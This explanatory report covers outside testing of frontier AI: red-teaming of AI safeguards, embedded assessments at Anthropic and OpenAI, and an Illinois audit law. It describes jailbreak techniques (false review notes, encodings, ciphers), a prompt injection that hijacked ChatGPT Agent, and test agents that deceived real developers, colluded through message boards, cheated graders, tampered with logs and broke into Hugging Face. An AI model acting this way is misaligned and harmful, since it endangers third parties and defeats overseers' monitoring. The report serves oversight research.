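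Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. But another set of monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it relied on the model's arguments that everything was simulated. A rule that ends any run on contact with an outside address would not depend on the model's account of its situation.

OpenAI promised on 4 August to review how it approves outside tests that involve internet access or reduced safeguards, and how it sets rules for isolation, monitoring and incident reporting. It does not appear to have published the results. Irregular disabled the faulty test, said it would have people review more of the models' actions, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to recheck fictional names regularly, since someone can register a matching website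 after a test is built.

Keeping tests offline makes them safer but can make a model look less capable than it is. Astra defeated no fully hardened targets in Irregular's offline tests, but a real attacker could let the model search for information and download tools. Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute both argue that some tests need internet access under controlled conditions, and the institute deliberately allowed it in its own July tests. Anthropic will consider exceptions to offline testing if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the permitted area.

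## Government institutes as outside testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models with public money, so neither depends on fees from the companies it tests. In 2025 they helped OpenAI and Anthropic fix serious flaws in their safeguards. In July 2026, models that AISI was testing tried to deceive and attack real people, partly because of how AISI had set up the test.

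### Role, funding and legal basis

The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, started with £100 million of public money, according to Longterm Wiki. The government argued at the time that governments could not make effective AI policy until they understood AI better. AISI therefore briefs officials on what new models can do and helps developers fix the weaknesses it finds.

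CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Its purpose is now more openly commercial. Its job under President Trump's AI Action Plan is to work with leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

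Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements with developers. The US government has not disclosed the details of its agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI needs a company's approval to publish, as OpenAI's paid assessors do.

Companies have several reasons to show these institutes more than they might show a vendor. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says governments have expertise in intelligence analysis and in how attackers operate. The institutes also sell nothing, whereas Gray Swan sells filters and works for several competing developers. OpenAI says the work lets it inform governments about the state of frontier AI. The work probably also earns OpenAI goodwill from officials who could regulate or buy its models.

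Government testers don't always get more access than vendors, though. The private firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked their attacks, while AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating in 2026.

### Attack, repair and retest in 2025

In May 2025 AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle, continuing through both launches that summer, in which AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on AISI's findings.

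Anthropic worked similarly with both institutes on its constitutional classifiers, the filters that Haize Labs and bounty participants had also attacked. The companies gave the institutes material that an ordinary attacker would never see.

| What the testers received | From | How it helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased versions of safeguards | Both companies | Finds flaws before launch |
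| Helpful-only models | Both | Shows how much harmful detail a successful attack should produce |
| Versions with only some safeguards on | Both | Lets testers defeat one layer at a time |
| Internal rules on forbidden content | Both | Directs effort at the requests the company most wants to block |
| The reasoning of safety-monitor models | OpenAI | Shows why a monitor caught or missed an attack |
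| The filters' numerical scores | Anthropic | Shows whether a blocked attack came close |
| Safeguard designs and known weaknesses | Anthropic | Saves time on rediscovering old flaws |

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some showed that harmful material could enter or leave the product without passing through moderation, and OpenAI changed the configuration to close those gaps. It fixed other problems by retraining its classifiers or changing how it enforced its policies. It also kept a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to test later versions of its monitors.

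The repaired system was still breakable. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become much stronger, and that by the end developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI, but a real attacker who set off that many flags would probably be banned before finishing. Bans would be less effective against someone who spread the work over many accounts.

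Testers found that they could get past an early Anthropic classifier by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded the whole harmful exchange. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch for one encoding would have left others usable. Other attacks used ciphers or split a harmful text into innocent-looking fragments. The testers also built software that repeatedly improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one.

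Anthropic says bounties produce many varied reports, while expert teams are better at catching subtle flaws that take deep knowledge of the system to find. That seems right, but most of the evidence comes from the companies. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and mostly refers readers to the two companies' posts. Neither company published attack success rates from before and after the repairs, so outsiders can't measure the improvement.

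### The attack on ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's best-known finding from 2025 was about ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI's team early access to learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released product.

The testers found two new conventional security flaws. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then they combined the flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems available to another user's agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

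The finding is a good argument for mixed teams, because a conventional penetration tester might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless and a jailbreak specialist might never have looked for them. But the attack would only just have met the 50% success rate that OpenAI's later Safety Bug Bounty requires for a hijacking.

OpenAI did not say how many times CAISI tried the attack. If it worked in 5 of 10 attempts, for example, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 81%. Even a 19% success rate would have justified an urgent fix.

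### AISI's 122 runs in July 2026

AISI's own testing went wrong less than a year later. AISI was running seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises, to compare the ranges. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

The prompt told each model to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the model could attack and named several off-limits systems, but did not explain how the model could use the internet.

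AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Sol also used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. One agent's misconduct therefore made further misconduct easier, so a repeat could give a very different rate.

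Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent. It tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files intended to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code.

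Sol's actions were less elaborate. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Sol registered accounts with six internet service providers of various kinds and got past four tests meant to block bots. It then put a malicious server online, but this failed because the server used a port that no real system would contact.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it in an isolated environment. These people had not agreed to take part in a test, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attack.

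### Detection and responsibility

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes, and they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

That was a quick response, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, and the agents' actions were not monitored in real time. An agent that didn't use Tor might have continued for longer.

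AISI accepts some responsibility. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or attacking systems over the internet. Some prompts contained errors that led an agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks these errors encouraged rule-breaking, though some agents also broke rules when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI also admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the lack of network restrictions more surprising than the attacks.

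AISI had recent warnings. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published an account of an earlier model that was given a task that was accidentally impossible and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

AISI opened the connection on purpose, whereas Irregular made a configuration error. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But both testers relied on models to stay within a boundary that the network did not enforce, and neither had monitoring that stopped the runs in time.

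AISI has been more open than Irregular. On 4 August, a week after the discovery, it published the number of runs, a breakdown by model and a technical report, although it told OpenAI only the day before publication. It promised finer control over network access, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also began searching past tests for similar behaviour. According to its list of posts, AISI reported on its security changes and the remaining work on 1 October. It said it intended to have METR review the incident, but METR does not appear to have published a review.

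It is still uncertain how far the agents understood that their targets were real. AISI called its early evidence mixed, and in September Anthropic was still planning its own assessment of the Mythos 5 transcripts.

### Cheating and its effect on scores

The July runs were an extreme case of a more common problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules. A model might search the internet for the answer, attack the computer it is running on, or probe the scoring software until it reveals the flag. All five models in the study tried to cheat in cyber tests, in up to 14.1% of runs.

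An AI monitor read the full record of each run and labelled the cheating. AISI adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples people had found. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats the rates as minimums.

Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable. When AISI questioned them afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and some seemed to think the rules allowed it. Their written reasoning often didn't mention cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

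Successful cheating that reviewers miss inflates a model's score. Suppose Tern captures the flag in 40 of 100 runs, but finds the answer online in 10 of them. Its success rate without cheating is 30%. If reviewers catch eight of the 10 cheats and count them as failures, they will report 32%. The error is more serious when testers ask whether a model can solve a challenge at least once, because a single undetected cheat can make an unsolved challenge count as solved.

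The 14.1% figure can't simply be subtracted from a score, because it counts attempts, many of which fail. AISI says its staff manually review the transcripts behind its published capability results and that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. The review is reassuring only about cheating that people can recognise, and it takes time that testers often lack before a launch.

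CAISI has the same problem. NIST reports that a search of CAISI's logs found models obtaining solutions they should not have had and exploiting the grading. Two institutes and METR have all found cheating, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one tester's setup. An outside report deserves less trust if it gives a hacking score without explaining how the testers checked for cheating.

### Comparison with paid vendors

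The institutes are more independent than vendors because they don't risk losing a fee if they write a harsh report. They can also test downloadable models without the developer's permission. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. But CAISI has a mandate to help American developers, so its interests partly overlap with theirs.

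Secrecy helps government testers but prevents the public from checking their results. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) says CAISI will test models in classified environments, where its staff could presumably use intelligence that a vendor would never see. AISI publishes much more, including Inspect, its free software for running tests, which other researchers can examine and use. Vendors usually keep their tests private.

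AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, is also larger than Irregular, which has about 35 employees. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Even with its larger staff, AISI still faces pressure from launch dates, and it could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 before the model's release.

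Unlike vendors, which have to please their customers, the institutes have to follow their governments. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. When AISI changed its name, Fortune (2025) quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, who feared that the government no longer saw bias and discrimination as a priority. CAISI's renegotiated agreements reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A change of minister could redirect either institute's work, but it would not directly affect a private company with many clients in the same way.

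### Agreements and powers in late 2026

CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It announced the last three agreements in May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they provide for testing models before release. AISI works with OpenAI and Anthropic, expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. None of these arrangements gives either institute the power to demand an unreleased model or block its launch.

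Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites a Financial Times report that the decision worried British officials. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that similar American organisations did get access, and that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release tests of its models.

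Anthropic gave no reason for not letting AISI test Mythos 5.1 before launch. It offered the model only to selected American organisations, but it had also restricted Mythos 5 and still let AISI test it. Five weeks earlier, AISI had failed to contain Mythos 5, which may have made Anthropic more cautious, though there is no public evidence of this. AISI could still find flaws after the launch, but they could no longer be found and repaired beforehand, as they had been in 2025.

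The US government has more influence over American developers. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that this work may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

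Under President Trump's executive order, developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* states that this is voluntary and that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, but lobbying shortened the period, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

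Developers can find it hard to refuse a request from the US government, even when compliance is voluntary. Chatham House reports that OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government had already imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, so developers know that it can act without their agreement. The British government has no comparable power over American companies.

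OpenAI has called for the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, as part of a single national safety regime. That could give CAISI more lasting authority than voluntary agreements do. A single regime would also suit OpenAI, which would otherwise have to follow different rules in different states.

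## METR and Redwood inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Government institutes and paid vendors mostly test models that a company is about to release. The model most responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an ordinary pre-release test would not have covered it. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, began to examine how AI companies supervise the models they use internally. Their staff worked inside the companies, an arrangement called an embedded assessment.

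### What changes inside the company

An evaluator who tests Tern through a remote interface can learn whether it will delete log files to hide a mistake, but not whether anyone at Tern's developer would notice. Whether anyone notices depends on which of the company's Tern agents a monitor watches, who reads the alerts, and what the agents can access in the meantime. AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and train other models. These internal agents may have fewer restrictions than the public versions and more access to sensitive systems.

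An embedded evaluator can examine a company's systems, question staff and read internal documents, much as an employee could. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, argues that evaluators need all three sources to check one against another. If a policy requires staff to review serious alerts within an hour, an evaluator can read the alert log, ask whoever was on duty last weekend what happened, and send a harmless test alert through the system. A remote tester given a copy of the company's monitoring system would struggle to confirm that it matched the real one, which changes constantly.

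Working on site can also be more secure, because remote testers need credentials that work over the internet and can be stolen. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had taken one of its access keys earlier in the year. The key was only for public models, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A company that hosts evaluators can give them its own laptops, record what they open, and stop them from taking copies.

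### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR's David Rein spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and METR published an account on 26 March 2026. Charnock and colleagues call the exercise the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company's internal systems. According to 4o4 AI's *Red-teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*, Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer questions and comment on his work. He found several previously unknown weaknesses, though METR said none severely undermined Anthropic's major claims.

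Anthropic fixed one of the weaknesses within 24 hours, but METR's public account describes no agreed procedure to follow if Anthropic had declined to fix it. The account also doesn't mention any test of what Anthropic's staff do once an alert reaches them. METR and Anthropic made only tentative plans for a follow-up.

METR used the findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a wider study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR private information and let it publish without their approval, which is more freedom than OpenAI's published contract excerpts usually allow. METR did remove some supporting context without marking each omission. The report examined whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, and METR judged that they plausibly could. Four months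 later, agents at OpenAI spent days organising themselves without permission.

### The Hugging Face break-in

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the test and meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

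ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared internal system. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

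About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says its models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

OpenAI's in-house testing had failed in several ways at once. It set impossible tasks, its isolation did not hold, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI's agents had also been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the company had missed or underestimated these earlier signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI now looks much more closely at what its agents write while reasoning, which tools they use and what they do with them.

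### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood work at its offices for two days at the end of July, while its own investigation was still under way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that they returned for two days from 5 August and two more from 15 August, because their drafts had raised questions and described gaps in the data. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

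The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, chosen by a broader search for agents that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the cheating. A report written after the planned two days might have misdescribed how the agents were organised.

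The investigators also used AI to help them read more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They established how the agents found each other, divided up the work and justified joining the attack. They traced about 95% of the activity to the unreleased prototype and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. At least 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false entries, but those the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot.

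The investigators could not answer other questions. They could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers, so they couldn't change the agents' circumstances to see whether the behaviour changed, as Anthropic did with its models after the incidents at Irregular. They had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for it. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

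The agreement also restricted what they could ask. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists several excluded subjects: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. The investigation stopped at 13 July, although the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after that date.

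On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR published its view that such investigations should establish the "motives" behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, METR could study the agents' stated reasons and the effect of the impossible tasks, but learned much less about training. One researcher there said OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain a good deal, but checking the claim was out of scope.

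The volume of material was also a problem, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading full-time would need roughly 65 years to read them all. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, the AI analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it submitted harmful code under an innocent description. METR found no sign that Sol had lied, but couldn't rule it out. Semafor took the episode as a setback for the idea that people can rely on AI to defend them against rogue AI.

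METR published its report on 26 August. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

### The design choices

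Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that a company and its evaluators have to make before they start.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment, other areas such as security | At least the first three |
| Information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
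| Duration | Fixed, flexible, continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Continuous work, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Settle all four in advance |
| Disclosure | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with the evaluator in control of the text |
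| Escalation | No procedure, a senior safety employee, the board, a government body | The senior employee first, then the board; government as a later addition |

The recommendation for continuous work is the most demanding. A company may change its monitoring the week after an evaluator leaves, and an evaluator who stays can check whether a repair still works. Other industries have precedents for this. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector present. But those inspectors have a legal right to be there, while an AI company can ask its evaluators to leave.

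Continuous access would also stop a company from inviting evaluators only when it expects a good result, as it may do when it arranges reviews one at a time. Surprise visits would prevent this too, but they are hard to organise when each visitor needs vetting and a company laptop.

The proposed alignment work would start before a model is finished. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of reasoning that mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one part of training. A model might later stop writing such thoughts down without behaving any differently. Evaluators who see only the final version would miss the change, but embedded evaluators could test versions saved during training.

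The paper proposes that evaluators should get any relevant information they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. METR and Redwood instead depended on OpenAI's willingness to grant each request. They say OpenAI was helpful, but another company might not be.

### A dispute over a bad result

Suppose evaluators are working inside Tern's developer, which has said publicly that a person reviews every serious alert about its internal agents within an hour. The evaluators check 120 alerts from the last quarter, find that 18 waited more than a day, and include this in their draft report.

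The company objects that six of the late alerts were drills, that the report names a piece of security software attackers could target, and that the number of late reviews is commercially sensitive because it would alarm customers.

Under the paper's recommendations, the company sees the draft before publication. The evaluators confirm that the six alerts were drills and remove them, which leaves 12 late reviews out of 114, or about 11%. The company has a narrow right to redact sensitive details, so the evaluators also delete the name of the software and state that the deletion doesn't affect their conclusion. The company may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, so the number of late reviews stays in.

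The evaluators recommend putting more reviewers on duty at weekends. A named senior employee, formally accountable for the company's response, decides this would cost too much. The company must publish that decision and the reasons for it. If the evaluators consider the problem serious enough, they can take it to the board. The board may side with the employee, but the next quarterly report would list the recommendation as outstanding and could show whether late reviews had become more common.

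The argument about commercial sensitivity is the weak point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits on redaction that would still let a company remove commercially sensitive information. The company and the evaluators could sincerely disagree about whether the 11% figure is sensitive or just embarrassing. The paper gives evaluators control of the text but does not specify who would settle such a dispute, or how serious a problem must be before it goes to the board. A contract could name an arbitrator and list examples of problems that should go to the board.

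Even so, the evaluators would be in a much stronger position than METR was in August. Under those terms, the company could have removed the figure, and the evaluators could only have indicated that something important was missing. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of everything except the purpose and dates of the review, but they leave it out of their final recommendations. The clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but companies with the most to hide would benefit most from it.

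### Leaks, capture, cost and staffing

Companies worry that evaluators working in their offices will learn more than they need to. Evaluators might overhear a conversation about an unreleased product, or pick up research methods that a competitor would pay for. Separate rooms, supervised access and a ban on taking copies outside reduce the risk. A company could also require evaluators to wait a year before joining a competitor, as some American bank examiners must before they work for a bank they supervised. The risk justifies these precautions but not refusing to let evaluators in, because employees already know far more than a visiting evaluator would, and many can move straight to a competitor.

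Companies may also fear lawsuits. If an evaluator documents a failure, a court may be able to obtain the document. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on a legal risk that a more secretive competitor avoids, which is an argument for making the assessments compulsory.

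I find it harder to answer the charge that evaluators will go easy on their hosts.

METR's own report gives this some support. METR says it needs good relationships with companies and knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It admits that this influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* disagreed about how much OpenAI's influence over the report mattered. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. Another thought it had serious limits but was much better than having only OpenAI's account. Both points are reasonable. The report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, so it isn't a whitewash, but readers can't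 tell what a freer investigation would have added.

Long stays could make the problem worse, since evaluators may become friends with the people whose work they judge. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. They also say evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties to the company. Even with these safeguards, the company could still end the arrangement.

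The cost is modest for companies of this size. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident slowed its model development and cost it a great deal, so an assessment that prevented one such incident would probably save many times its price. Evaluators also have more money than they used to. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Finding qualified people is harder. If five companies each hosted four evaluators, with a second team of four to rotate in at each company, the work would take 40 people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field has a few hundred dedicated staff. If it has about 300, the work would occupy more than an eighth of them. Few of these staff could match a company's senior alignment researchers, and waiting periods before taking a job at an AI company would put some candidates off. For now, companies and evaluators may have to choose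 between continuous work at one or two companies and shorter visits to more of them.

### Promises and progress by December

In September 2026 Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues describe only Anthropic's commitment as ongoing. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing their companies to anything specific. These commitments are voluntary, unlike the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

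On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents. They found several previously unknown weaknesses. The exercise was much like the one at Anthropic in March, except that two people took part instead of one. METR also reviewed the parts of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment and automated research, and agreed to investigate the Claude hacking incidents.

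These were separate projects with limited subjects. As of December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced that a permanent outside team has started work, or to have published the terms for one. It is too early to call the promises broken, because even if a team had begun in September, its first quarterly report would not have been due until December.

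## Illinois SB 315 and the EU code: outside review as a duty

No law requires an AI company to host embedded evaluators, so Anthropic and OpenAI could end those arrangements. Other kinds of outside review are becoming harder to avoid. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published rules. A European Union code already calls for developers to let outsiders test their most advanced models.

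### The voluntary baseline

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will manage severe risks. Charnock and colleagues collected the passages on outside testing from these frameworks. Anthropic's says that external parties will take part in evaluations "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's uses the same phrase. OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". A company could launch a model without any outside testing and truthfully say that none was feasible in the time available.

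*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

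Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, employees who check other employees' work. An outside auditor would normally start from internal auditors' records, though the score doesn't measure outside testing itself. Stelling and colleagues also found that phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment.

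The scores are limited because most of the researchers worked for SaferAI, which had helped develop the ideal framework behind the criteria, and because they graded companies' written frameworks rather than their practices. But the wording of those frameworks matters more now than when they were purely voluntary, because Illinois auditors will have to measure companies against it.

### What Illinois requires

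Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. California and New York have similar transparency laws but do not require audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

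The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts towards the 10²⁶ threshold.

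The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires a company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of AI, and avoid materially false statements about any of this. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A prompt injection that leaked one customer's emails would fall outside the definition.

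Lawyers describe the audit in different ways. DLA Piper (2026) calls it a compliance audit, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says auditors will examine "model risks and mitigations". The Act's text supports the first, narrower reading. The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model.

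The Act also doesn't require anyone else outside the company to test a model. In its framework, the company must describe how it "approaches" the use of third parties to assess risks and protections, and in its report on each new model, it must say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently meet both requirements by writing that it uses outsiders as appropriate and that it used none for this model.

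Neither the company nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The Act doesn't require companies to change auditors periodically.

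The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, but must describe and justify each type of redaction where it can do so safely.

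The auditor reports to the company, and the company sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for access to the report, the company may redact that version too. Enforcement officials might therefore never see a finding that the company considers a trade secret unless they obtain it in court.

**Dates and penalties.** The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. It sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028. Only the attorney general can sue. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

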